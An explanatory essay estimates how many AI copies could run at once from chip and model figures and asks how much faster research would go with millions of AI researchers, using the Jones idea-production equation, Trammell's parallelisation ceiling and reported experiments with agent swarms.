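A chess position typically has about 35 legal moves. A full-width search examines every possible sequence of moves, so looking *d* half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn) means examining about 35^*d* positions. Since 35^4 is about 1.5 million, a million times more computing power extends the search by just under four half-moves, or about two turns for each player. Seeing that much further will still win many games against an otherwise equal opponent. *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues more generally that small differences in how large a problem one can solve may have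 large consequences.

Better methods can get around the limits on search. The rules and the current position contain everything needed to solve a chess position, and the difficulty is the number of possibilities. A program can skip most of them if it can tell that they don't matter. Alpha–beta pruning, a classic technique, stops examining a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than an alternative. It gives the same answer as the full-width search, and if it guesses well which moves to try first, it needs to examine only about the square root of the number of positions. The same million-fold increase then lets the program search nearly eight half-moves deeper. Deutsch attributes every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's 1948 design to narrowing the search in ways like this, which leaves out faster hardware but is right about the main idea.

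The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, shows how much methods can matter. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10^16 different trips, which would take a computer that checks a billion per second about two years. In the same time, a computer a million times faster could check every trip through at most 24 cities. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that better algorithms have solved problems of up to 85,900 cities exactly and have come within 0.0474% of the shortest length for a tour of 1,904,711 cities.

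This doesn't work for every search. Cryptographers design ciphers so that an attacker has no known shortcut to the key, and adding 20 bits to the key cancels a million-fold increase in the attacker's speed. But an attacker can often avoid the search. The same essay describes how the US National Security Agency, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, accessed encrypted data by tampering with hardware in the post, planting weaknesses in software and stealing keys.

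Even a far more capable mind couldn't predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon two months from now, because it would lack the necessary information. Two states of the atmosphere can be too similar for any instrument to tell apart and still lead to different weather two months later. Both fit all the measurements, so no amount of reasoning can identify the right one. A better mind could still remove errors that come from bad models and give more accurate odds of rain.

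It might, however, try to control the weather instead of predicting it. The essay quotes a paraphrase of the mathematician John von Neumann's hope for this: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." The growth that ruins forecasts would help, because a push would also grow a million-fold in 40 days. But aiming a single push at a result that far ahead would require the same impossible measurements. A controller would have to keep measuring and correcting, with sensors and machinery spread across much of the planet.

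## How many copies could run at once, and how fast?

The number of copies that could run at once is easier to estimate than what a better mind could do, because it depends on hardware, and analysts know roughly how many AI chips exist and how fast they run. Published estimates still differ by factors of a hundred or more, mainly because analysts make different assumptions about the size of the model and how much text each copy reads.

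### From a training run to a population of copies

Engineers count computation in FLOP, single operations such as one multiplication or one addition. To process a token, a model uses each of its weights in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with 500 billion weights needs about a trillion FLOP per token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and only those active weights count. Training takes about three times as much computation per token, because the chips must also calculate how to adjust each weight.

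The cluster that becomes free when training ends is very large, because it had to get through trillions of tokens in a few months. In 2023 Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might progress, worked out what this meant for GPT-4 on the blog Planned Obsolescence:

- Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If it took four months, or about 10 million seconds, the cluster performed 3 × 10^18 FLOP per second.
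- Under the Chinchilla rule, a finding that developers get the most from a training budget with about 20 tokens of text per weight, a model trained with that much computation has about 500 billion weights. It needs 10^12 FLOP per token.
- Dividing the first number by the second gives 3 million tokens per second.
- At 10 tokens per second each, that is enough for 300,000 copies.

One stored set of weights can serve many copies at the same time, so the cluster doesn't need to store 300,000 sets, which Davidson noted would not fit in its memory.

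Lukas Finnveden derived a general formula in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023). Suppose a model has *p* weights, trains on *m* tokens per weight for *N* seconds, and needs *k* FLOP per weight to process a token. Training then takes 3*kmp*² FLOP, so the cluster performs 3*kmp*²/*N* FLOP per second. Running the model takes *kp* FLOP per token, and the division gives

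3*mp*/*N* tokens per second.

Since *mp* is the number of training tokens, this is three times the rate at which the cluster processed tokens during training. Davidson assumes GPT-4 was trained on 10 trillion tokens in 10 million seconds, or a million tokens per second, and tripling that gives his 3 million. The formula also implies that if a model is ten times as large and is trained for the same time on ten times as much text, its training cluster can run ten times as many copies. Davidson used this pattern to project millions of copies for GPT-5 and tens of millions for GPT-6.

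Finnveden then imagined a year-long training run on a quarter of the world's AI chips as of 2023, or 10^21 FLOP per second. With *k* = 4 (to allow for chips that do useful work only half the time) and *m* = 20, the model would have 1.1 × 10^13 weights, and the same chips could then run it at about 23 million tokens per second. That is enough for roughly 500,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each. One line of the post mistakenly gives 1.6 × 10^13 weights, which would allow only 16 million tokens per second, while the smaller number reproduces his answer. Finnveden inferred that copies would outnumber human AI researchers well before each copy was as good as a researcher, and that AI's first large effects would therefore come from a lot of mediocre or specialised thinking.

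Jacob Steinhardt's *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023) assumes that humans think at 380 words, or about 500 tokens, per minute. At that rate, the computation used to train GPT-3 could have run the model for 900 billion tokens, equivalent to 3,400 years of human thought. For a leading model in 2030, the paper forecasts enough computation for 1.8 million years of human thought, with a 50% chance that the true figure falls between 400,000 and 10 million years. If the training run lasted 1.2 years, the cluster could run 1.5 million copies at human speed.

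Steinhardt added that copies running at five times human speed could finish the 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. This is true only if the cluster could also finish the training run in 2.4 months. The cluster in his example would need 1.2 years for the same work, whether it ran 1.5 million copies at human speed or 300,000 copies five times as fast.

Amodei estimated that the clusters he expected by about 2027 could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. By Steinhardt's measure of human speed, one million such copies would produce 83 million to 830 million tokens per second.

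### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

OpenAI had already reached the lower end of that range by 2025, at least in tokens. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimated that OpenAI used the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 44% of its total, to run models. Epoch put GPT-5 at 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which implied 10 to 100 trillion tokens per day. As a check, Epoch multiplied an estimated 4 billion daily ChatGPT messages by 4,000 tokens each and added a quarter for other customers, which gave 20 trillion. Its median estimate was 19 trillion tokens per day, or 220 million per second.

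The most detailed recent estimate covers all of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200 and GB300 chips. At the end of 2025 there were 3.4 million of them, with about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how fast these chips could run Kimi K2.6, an open model about as capable as GPT-5, and adjusts the result to fit 111 real test runs of its predecessor. The estimated total is 500 million to 20 billion output tokens per second, depending on how much each copy has to read.

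AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a widely read scenario published in 2025, predicts that a leading company will be running about a million superintelligent copies at the end of 2027. Each copy would run at 500 words per second, and together they would use only 6% of the company's computing power.

The last column of the table makes these estimates comparable by dividing each total by 35 tokens per second, the minimum speed that Epoch assumes users will accept. The results therefore don't always match the number of copies in the original estimates.

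| Estimate | Hardware | Tokens per second | Copies at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned Obsolescence | GPT-4's training cluster | 3 million | 86,000 |
| Finnveden | A quarter of the world's AI chips in 2023 | 23 million | 660,000 |
| Steinhardt | Training cluster of a 2030 model | 12.5 million | 360,000 |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's chips for running models, 2025 | 220 million | 6.3 million |
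| Epoch AI | All GB200 and GB300 chips, end of 2025 | 500 million to 20 billion | 14 million to 570 million |
| AI 2027 | 6% of a leading company's computing power, end of 2027 | 670 million | 19 million |

OpenAI's estimated output in 2025 was more than 15 times what Steinhardt expected from a 2030 training cluster, mostly because the models turned out smaller. Under the Chinchilla rule, the training budget he assumed implies a model that needs about 18 trillion FLOP per token, at least 30 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-5. The number of copies therefore depends heavily on how large an expert-level model would have to be, which nobody knows yet.

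### What the simple division leaves out

Kimi K2.6 has 32 billion active weights, so it needs about 64 billion FLOP per token. Together, the Blackwell chips could perform 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP per second at their advertised speed. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 660 billion tokens per second, which is 33 times Epoch AI's highest figure and 1,300 times its lowest.

Much of the difference arises because copies read as well as write. Epoch considered copies that read 8,000, 25,000 or 128,000 tokens for every 1,000 they write. The first is typical of general use, and the other two resemble the work of coding agents. If reading a token takes as much computation as writing one, 660 billion output tokens per second falls to 73 billion, 25 billion and 5 billion. Epoch's figures are 20 billion, 6 billion and 500 million. Most of the remaining gap comes from the extra work of relating each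 token to everything before it, and from chips that run below their advertised speed. Epoch also assumed that every request is processed from scratch, whereas an agent can often reuse earlier processing, so the lowest figure may be too low for long tasks.

Memory limits how many copies can run at once, however fast the chips can calculate. Copies can share weights, but each needs its own working memory, called the KV cache, for what it has read. For Kimi K2.6, this cache takes about 280 megabytes per 8,000 tokens, so a copy with 128,000 tokens of context needs about 4.5 gigabytes. A rack of 72 GB200 chips has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, of which the weights take up half a terabyte. The rest has room for about 46,000 copies with 8,000 tokens of context each, or about 2,900 copies with 128,000 tokens each.

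**Speed per copy.** To write each token, the rack's chips must fetch all the model's weights from memory, which takes at least 0.87 milliseconds. They can use the same fetch for every copy on the rack. In Epoch's idealised calculation, a single copy with a short context would write about 1,150 tokens per second. With 870 copies on the rack, each would still write about 770, and the total output would be 580 times as high. Beyond that point the rack has no spare computing power, so adding copies only slows down the others. Real racks are considerably slower, but a developer who wants a few very fast copies still gives up much of the total output.

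In his example, Davidson assumed that running fewer copies faster would not reduce total output, so 10 million copies at human speed could become 100,000 at 100 times human speed. Steinhardt estimated that making copies *k*² times as fast divides total output by *k*. By his rule, a hundredfold speed-up cuts output by nine tenths, so the 10 million copies would become 10,000 rather than 100,000. He expected copies to run at about five times human speed by default in 2030, and at 125 times if a developer accepted one fifth as much total output.

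Ordinary speeds have come close to his forecast. Epoch's spot checks in 2026 found that leading models wrote about 30 to 60 tokens per second, or four to seven times the human rate of 500 per minute. According to a later comment on Finnveden's post, specialised hardware could run a large open model at 1,000 tokens per second, about 120 times the human rate. Amodei's range of 10 to 100 times is therefore physically possible for at least some current models. A million times human speed would require more than 8 million tokens per second from a single copy, which is far beyond any existing hardware.

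The chips that could run a million AI researchers are also needed to train new models, run experiments and serve customers. OpenAI's total computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, but it also had about a billion users to serve. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the combined share of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI at 20 to 30% of the AI computing power in operation then.

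The whole fleet of Blackwell chips could run about 170 million copies of Kimi K2.6 with a medium context of 25,000 tokens. A company that had a tenth of the chips and gave 6% of those to its own research, the share in AI 2027's forecast, could run about a million. With 128,000 tokens, it could run only about 86,000.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity to run a fixed model grows 3.4-fold per year. A November 2026 entry in its *Our latest work* puts growth in capacity for agents' workloads at 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power. But demand for tokens seems to be growing faster still, at about tenfold per year. If that continues, running a large population of copies will mean outbidding customers for the same chips.

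### From copies to workers

A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works about 2,000 of them. A million copies that run all year at ten times human speed therefore supply

1,000,000 × 10 × 8,760 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 44 million

people's working hours, close to the 50 million people in Amodei's later picture. At 100 times human speed they would supply the hours of 440 million people.

"Human speed" is uncertain. Steinhardt's 380 words per minute comes from research on inner speech, which mostly consists of fragments. When the researcher expanded the fragments into full sentences, the rate rose to about 4,200 words per minute, and by that standard a copy at "ten times human speed" is no faster than a person. Steinhardt chose the lower figure because it is close to the speeds at which people read and listen. AI 2027's forecast implies a rate of 600 words per minute.

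A copy may also need many more tokens than a person for the same task. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a skilled human an hour. An hour of human thought at 500 tokens per minute is only 30,000 tokens. A copy running at ten times that rate would need between 20 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes for the task, so it could be anywhere from about three times as fast as the human to about three times as slow. Some other tasks take fewer tokens than expected. Epoch notes that GPT-5 translates with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest.

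This is the main reason Epoch's estimate of OpenAI's "digital workers" is so uncertain. If one GPT-5 token is worth one token of human thought, 19 trillion tokens per day match the output of 80 million people working eight-hour days. Estimating from the software tasks instead gives 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch combined the two methods into a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It also mentions an older approach, which divides available computing power by a rough estimate of what a human brain uses and gives only about 100,000.

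All these figures apply only to tasks the model can do. GPT-5 couldn't do most jobs from start to finish however many tokens it used, and Epoch AI says its 7 million workers don't amount to 7 million jobs. Better models have narrowed this gap but not closed it. In November 2026, Epoch reported giving six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees.

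A copy can also waste hours on work it is able to do. It may wait for an experiment to finish, repeat another copy's work, or follow a mistaken idea until someone corrects it. Steinhardt guessed that a 2030 model would work for several human days before it needed outside feedback. At five times human speed, each copy would need feedback every few hours, and a million copies would create an enormous amount of work for whoever supplies it. Even if every copy stays busy and on track, doubling the hours may not double the discoveries, because adding researchers usually brings diminishing returns.

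### How many agents companies run now

In a loose sense, millions of copies already run at once. Epoch cites an estimate that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens per second. If one token in nine is output, as in Epoch's general-use case, that would be enough for about 16 million copies, each writing 35 tokens per second. But most of them would be answering unrelated questions, and many would be copies of small models.

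Far fewer copies work inside individual companies. Aditya Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. If coding tools read 25 tokens for each one they write, as Epoch assumes, that equals about 25,000 copies writing around the clock. A single mathematics project, described later, used 10,000 agents, about a third as many as Anthropic's platform.

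Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions that month. With 30,000 agents, that is about 45 decisions per agent per hour, or one every 80 seconds. A copy that writes 35 tokens per second could produce 2,800 tokens in that time, so the agents may have been reasoning at length between decisions or waiting for programs to run. The published figures don't distinguish between these two possibilities.

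Even at human speed, 30,000 agents running all year would do as many hours of work as about 131,000 full-time workers. Epoch put the combined staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000 in 2025. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August and worked fully autonomously on none of it, though by hours alone Anthropic's agents should have been doing nearly all of its research and engineering.

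## How much faster does research go with more researchers?

A factory that doubles its workers, machines and materials can at least double its output, because it can do everything twice. A laboratory that doubles in size may not double its output, because both halves could pursue the same idea and make the same discovery, and a second copy of a proof or a blueprint adds almost nothing to the first. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that extra researchers speed up progress only to the extent that they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

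### The equation for the growth of knowledge

Most economic models of this process descend from one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In the notation most common today, the equation is

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

- *A* is the stock of knowledge or technology, which economists infer from its effects. For AI software, it can stand for how much a model achieves with a given amount of computation.
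- d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which that stock grows.
- *L* is research effort, for example the number of researchers at work.
- δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- λ (lambda), the parallelisation parameter, determines how much faster progress goes when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress.
- β (beta) determines how quickly new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates.

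Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of knowledge, δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β).

λ and β describe different kinds of diminishing returns. If ten laboratories race to find the same gene, most of their effort is redundant, and a λ below 1 accounts for the loss. If the remaining genes take longer to find because earlier researchers found the easy ones, that is the effect of β. Sending nine of the ten laboratories home would end the duplication, but it wouldn't make the remaining genes any easier to find.

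*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 for the economy as a whole. With these values, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.68 times as fast (2^0.75). But each time knowledge doubles, the research workforce must grow 9.2-fold (2^(2.4/0.75)) to keep the growth rate the same. A fixed number of researchers therefore can't sustain exponential growth in models of this kind, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes.

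The best-known evidence for β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017). Chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years for decades, but by the end of the period studied, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom, Jones and colleagues count researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. The OECD calls attention to this "effective number of researchers" because many readers mistake it for a head count.

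### What a million-fold increase would do

If the number of researchers in a field suddenly rose a million-fold, progress would at first be 1,000,000^λ times as fast by this equation.

| λ | Speed of progress with a million times as many researchers | Time needed for what used to be a year's progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 times | 32 seconds |
| 0.75 | 31,600 times | 17 minutes |
| 0.5 | 1,000 times | 9 hours |
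| 0.2 | 16 times | 23 days |

These are starting speeds. Ideas would then get harder to find as knowledge grew, at a rate that depends on β.

A million AI copies would be a million-fold increase only in a field with one researcher. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers once AI reaches expert level in AI research, if it costs about as much to run as today's systems. The leading companies now employ thousands. Going from thousands to millions is about a thousandfold increase, which would make progress 178 times as fast if λ is 0.75, 32 times if it is 0.5, and 4 times if it is 0.2.

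A low λ reduces the gain from adding researchers who work in parallel, but not the gain from making each researcher faster. A researcher who thinks ten times faster duplicates nobody's work, so progress is ten times as fast whatever λ is, if the experiments can keep up. By Steinhardt's rule of thumb, a company that makes its AI copies 100 times faster can run only a thousandth as many on the same chips. If λ is 0.5, having fewer copies slows research by a factor of 32, but with the extra speed, research still goes about three times as fast overall. If λ is 0.75, having fewer copies slows research by a factor of 178, which outweighs the extra speed, so the company should keep the larger, slower population. The two options are equally good when λ is two thirds.

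### Why λ is hard to measure

Historical data mostly reveal the ratio of λ to β. If knowledge and the research workforce both grow at steady rates, the equation requires λ times the growth rate of the workforce to equal β times the growth rate of knowledge. Dividing the growth rate of knowledge by that of the workforce gives λ/β, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls *r*. Any values of λ and β with this ratio fit equally well.

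Suppose that knowledge has grown by 1% a year while the number of researchers grew by 3.2% a year. Three economists could explain this history with different values:

- λ = 1 and β = 3.2
- λ = 0.5 and β = 1.6
- λ = 0.2 and β = 0.64

All three economists' values fit the data perfectly. If the workforce becomes a million times larger and stays that size, knowledge doubles in a little over two hours under the first economist's values, 46 days under the second's, and five and a half years under the third's.

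*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys the statistical methods researchers use for this problem, from simple calculations to regression, maximum likelihood and Bayesian inference. A regression can in principle separate λ from β by checking whether growth responds to changes in the workforce after allowing for how much is already known. This requires periods when the workforce and existing knowledge changed differently, but over the past century both mostly rose together. A Bayesian analysis starts with a plausible range for λ and updates it with the data, so when the data contain little information, the answer stays close to the starting assumption.

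Other causes of slow growth can also distort the estimates. *Did R&D Misallocation Contribute to Slower Growth?* (Lehr, 2026) estimates that 32% of the recent slowdown in US productivity growth came from worsening allocation of research spending among firms. If that is right, attributing the whole slowdown to ideas getting harder to find would overestimate β.

For AI research, Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 across three subfields. A value of 1.5 could mean either λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5 or λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2. A thousand times as many researchers would initially make progress 178 times as fast in the first case, but only 8 times as fast in the second.

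The historical increase in researchers is also small compared with a million-fold jump. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold, according to Chan and colleagues. Over those decades researchers also gained photocopiers, email, online journals and shared databases, which made it easier to divide up work. How research responded to gradual growth with steadily improving tools is a poor guide to what would happen if the number of researchers jumped enormously in a year.

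### Would cloning one good researcher avoid the problem?

Part of the reason λ is below 1 for people may not apply to copies. In an online exchange about whether AI could trigger a rapid takeoff, one participant asked readers to imagine a machine that can duplicate a talented machine-learning researcher called Ava. A company that keeps hiring engineers from a limited pool has to settle for weaker candidates, but each copy of Ava would be as good as the original. The copies would start with the same ideas and training, but they could retrain and come up with new ideas, as engineers do now. The participant concluded that the number of effective researchers should rise roughly in proportion to the computing power available to run them.

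His critic agreed that a few extra Avas would probably raise output in proportion, but said that many more would turn the company into a "groupthink factory" in which every engineer had Ava's blind spots. The first participant had also argued that the copies would work on different tasks in parallel rather than all trying to improve the same answer. The critic answered that quality seemed to matter more than quantity here, and asked whether five instances of ChatGPT would produce ideas for a research project five times as good as one instance's.

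Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides are discussing different quantities. The defender claims that doubling the computing power doubles *L*, the number of researchers, without lowering their quality. The critic's claim is about λ, which reflects what those researchers achieve together. Both claims can be true. Cloning removes one cause of diminishing returns, but it doesn't prevent duplicated effort and may increase it, because researchers with the same knowledge and habits are more likely to try the same thing first. Assigning the copies different tasks avoids this only while there are enough separate tasks worth doing.

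### Power laws, logarithms and ceilings

So far λ has been a constant, which means the returns to extra researchers follow a power law, where every doubling of their number multiplies the speed of progress by the same factor. Returns could also diminish in two other ways. With logarithmic returns, each doubling *adds* the same amount to the speed. With saturating returns, the speed approaches a maximum that no number of researchers can exceed.

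Suppose an experiment finds that ten researchers work four times as fast as one. Three curves go through both points:

| Type of returns | Formula for *n* researchers | 10 researchers | 100 researchers | 1,000,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | *n*^0.602 | 4 times | 16 times | 4,096 times |
| Logarithmic | 1 + 3 log₁₀ *n* | 4 times | 7 times | 19 times |
| Saturating | 6*n*/(*n* + 5) | 4 times | 5.7 times | 6 times |

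The saturating formula describes a job in which one sixth of the work has to be done in sequence, so the job takes at least a sixth of the original time however many people share the rest. The three curves are far enough apart at 100 researchers for a good experiment to distinguish them, but results from teams of ten would be almost useless for predicting what a million researchers could do.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a version of the equation in which λ falls as the number of researchers grows. Suppose, for example, that λ is 0.75 for the first tenfold increase and drops by 0.1 for each tenfold increase after that. A million-fold increase is six of these steps, and the exponents (0.75, 0.65, 0.55, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25) add up to 3. Progress would then be 1,000 (10^3) times as fast, compared with 31,600 times if λ had stayed at 0.75.

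The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, expects copies of current models to fall well short of a power law on hard problems. He accepts that more agents can solve many problems faster, but reads the available experiments as showing that adding agents improves their ability to solve harder problems very little, and that this improvement may stop. The equation for knowledge doesn't make this distinction, so in it enough easy progress adds up to a breakthrough. If some breakthroughs need an insight that no copy can have, the equation will overestimate progress at any value of λ.

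### Trammell's ceiling

Trammell argues that no constant λ above zero can hold for unlimited numbers of researchers. His example is a factory in which robots build robots. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, would double the factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find, implement and test possible improvements, probably several times over.

The standard equation implies that enough engineers could double the factory's productivity in any amount of time, however short. Suppose 100 engineers would take a year. Ten minutes is about 1/52,600 of a year, so with λ = 0.75, doubling productivity in ten minutes would take 52,600^(1/0.75), or about two million, times as many engineers. That is about 200 million engineers. With a lower λ, the number would be larger but still finite.

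He therefore proposes a ceiling on how much research effort people can use at one time. The ceiling depends on what he calls "parallelization technology", which is whatever lets researchers divide, carry out, coordinate and combine their work. For example, an accurate simulator of the factory would raise the ceiling because engineers could test many changes at once instead of waiting for the production line. If *P* is the ceiling, the equation uses the smaller of *L* and *P* in place of *L*.

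A limit on how many researchers a field can use can greatly reduce the speedup. For example, a field might have 1,000 researchers and present methods that could make use of at most 50,000. With λ = 0.75, a million-fold increase in researchers would then speed up progress by a factor of 50^0.75, or about 19, instead of 31,600, because researchers beyond the first 50,000 would add nothing.

Two main things limit how much adding researchers can speed up AI research. The first is that each step of a training run depends on the results of the one before. More chips allow more runs at the same time, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten each run. The second is coordination, because a million researchers are useful only if they can avoid overlapping plans, learn from each other's results, divide the promising directions sensibly among themselves and combine their work.

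No company could have enough chips to skip the planning, run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Trammell illustrates this with a model that has 10 trillion weights. Even if each weight could only be 0 or 1, the model would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. With current technology, a device that stored them all would be so large that light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

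Copies should be much easier to coordinate than people because they can start with the same knowledge of a project and share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once, when machines take over from human researchers. A population that keeps growing could still reach the new ceiling, and progress would then depend on how quickly the ceiling rises.

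This matters most if AI improves the software that runs AI researchers, so that their number grows with each advance. He distinguishes three cases:

1. The ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of researchers. It never gets in the way, and the standard models are right.
2. It rises more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than technology in general. Progress still accelerates without limit, only more slowly.
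3. It rises just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

A simplified calculation assumes that software twice as good runs twice as many researchers on the same chips, and that the ceiling grows in proportion to *A*^*p*. Once the ceiling takes effect, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to *A*^(λ*p* − β). With λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, if *p* is 1 or more, the ceiling keeps up with the number of researchers and growth accelerates as it would without one. If *p* is 0.8, the exponent falls from 0.25 to 0.1, so growth accelerates more gently. If *p* is two thirds, the exponent is zero and growth is steady. If *p* is less than two thirds, growth slows down.

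Existing forecasts leave *p* out. For instance, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown, and finds that software has probably improved faster. Trammell still considers such comparisons informative, because if software had improved more slowly than effort grew, there would be no explosion in his model either. Since software seems to have improved faster, the outcome also depends on the ceiling. He thinks coordination has usually kept up with the number of researchers. If so, historical data would contain few signs of a ceiling even if one lies not far above current numbers.

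The argument that there must be a ceiling is convincing, but it doesn't establish how high the ceiling is. A ceiling equivalent to a billion researchers wouldn't affect a forecast about a million copies. Trammell says that limits on parallel work won't necessarily prevent or even delay an intelligence explosion. He also lists ways automation could speed up research without more researchers. Copies could develop better judgement about which projects to pursue, and they presumably won't leave to found competing companies. Developers might eventually make copies more varied in their thinking than a human team of the same size, though today's copies are much less varied.

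### Measuring λ with AI agents

Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for the same length of time, an experiment that would be very hard to do with people. The problem could be how to reduce the cost of training NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. Because every group would start with the same knowledge, differences between their results would come mostly from λ rather than β. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how quickly the ceiling can rise.

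Toby Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Ord calls λ the "stepping on toes" parameter and explains that more workers finish a task sooner but usually spend more hours on it in total. With *n* agents, the time falls by a factor of *n*^λ, while the total hours of work rise by a factor of *n*^(1 − λ). If λ is 0.5, a hundred agents finish in a tenth of the time one agent would take, but spend ten times as many hours in total. If λ is 0.7, they finish in about a 25th of the time and spend about four times as many hours.

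Ord describes his range as "very much in line with estimates from economists" for human teams. This is some evidence that copies currently get in each other's way about as much as people do, despite their advantages in sharing information. It is much weaker evidence about a million copies, because the largest swarm OpenAI has described had 10,000 agents. Under a power law with λ = 0.6, going from 10,000 agents to a million would make progress another 16 times as fast, but if there is a ceiling, there could be no further gain.

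The estimate may also change as developers get better at training agents to work together. Understanding AI cites research from Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, which found that teams of agents help most on long tasks where they can check their progress along the way. AI research often involves such tasks, so λ could be higher there. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, doubts that swarms of agents will make AI research 100 times faster soon, though he doesn't rule out a threefold speed-up. With λ between 0.5 and 0.7, making research three times as fast would take about five to nine times as many agents, and making it 100 times as fast would take roughly 700 to 10,000 times as many.

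## What has happened when many agents worked on one problem?

AI companies and academic researchers have put groups of two to about 10,000 agents to work on single problems. The groups have rebuilt a database program, written a compiler and produced a proof that OpenAI says settles a famous question about fluids. To judge how much the numbers contributed, we need to know what one agent would have done, and there are three ways a swarm can do better than one agent:

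- It can reach the same answer sooner.
- It can reach a better answer with the same total compute. Ten agents working for an hour use roughly as much as one agent working for ten hours, and may have more to show for it.
- It can reach an answer that a single agent would never reach, however long it ran.

Each of these claims needs its own comparison, though people often take evidence for one as evidence for another. To test a claim about speed, researchers must time how long the swarm and the single agent each take to reach the same result. To test a claim about compute, they must give the single agent as many hours as all the swarm's agents used in total. The claim about unreachable answers is the hardest to establish, because nobody can run a single agent forever. Researchers can at best give it ample time and see whether it stops making progress.

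### The same answer sooner

Anthropic compared groups of 1, 10, 30 and 100 agents in its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks. According to Understanding AI, going from one agent to ten brought the biggest improvement, and larger groups added much less. After two hours, the group of 100 was far ahead of the groups of 10 and 30, but those two caught up when they had more time.

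This result is mainly about speed. One hundred agents use 200 agent-hours in two hours, while ten agents need 20 hours to use as many. If the ten caught up in less than 20 hours, the larger group used more agent-hours to reach the same point sooner.

Earlier tests often didn't separate speed, quality and compute. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) describes Claude Research, an Anthropic product in which several copies search for information in parallel. It cut the time for complex queries by up to 90% and scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on Anthropic's internal test. It also used 3.75 times as many tokens, so the test doesn't show how much of the higher score came from teamwork and how much from extra compute.

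Teams can also be slower than one agent. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) tested OpenAI's Sol model on programming tasks, either alone or as the leader of a team with four or five workers on average. The teams scored higher but cost more, and teams in which the leader waited for its workers took 3.5 to 3.8 times as long as a single agent. The gains were largest on the easy tasks.

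Part of the delay comes from getting organised. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trained a lead agent (the "CEO") to "hire" other agents, then tested such organisations on 49 open-ended research and engineering problems that allowed up to 12 hours of work. A single agent took about 18 minutes to reach half its maximum score, while the organisations took 20 to 23 minutes because they had to hire and plan first. The best size of organisation overtook the single agent after about 24 minutes, but the final differences were small, and organisations with eight hires finished slightly below the single agent.

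### What poor coordination costs

Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, has seen problems in much larger groups of agents. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes two of Cursor's projects. In the earlier one, a swarm built a web browser from scratch. The browser worked as a proof of concept but fell far short of polished software.

The later project was to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, in the programming language Rust. The agents had the 835-page SQLite manual, but no access to the original code, its tests or the internet. Planner agents divided the job into pieces and worker agents wrote the code. Cursor ran its old and new swarm software for four hours each, with the same models, and graded the results on a test suite the agents didn't know about, which contained millions of database queries.

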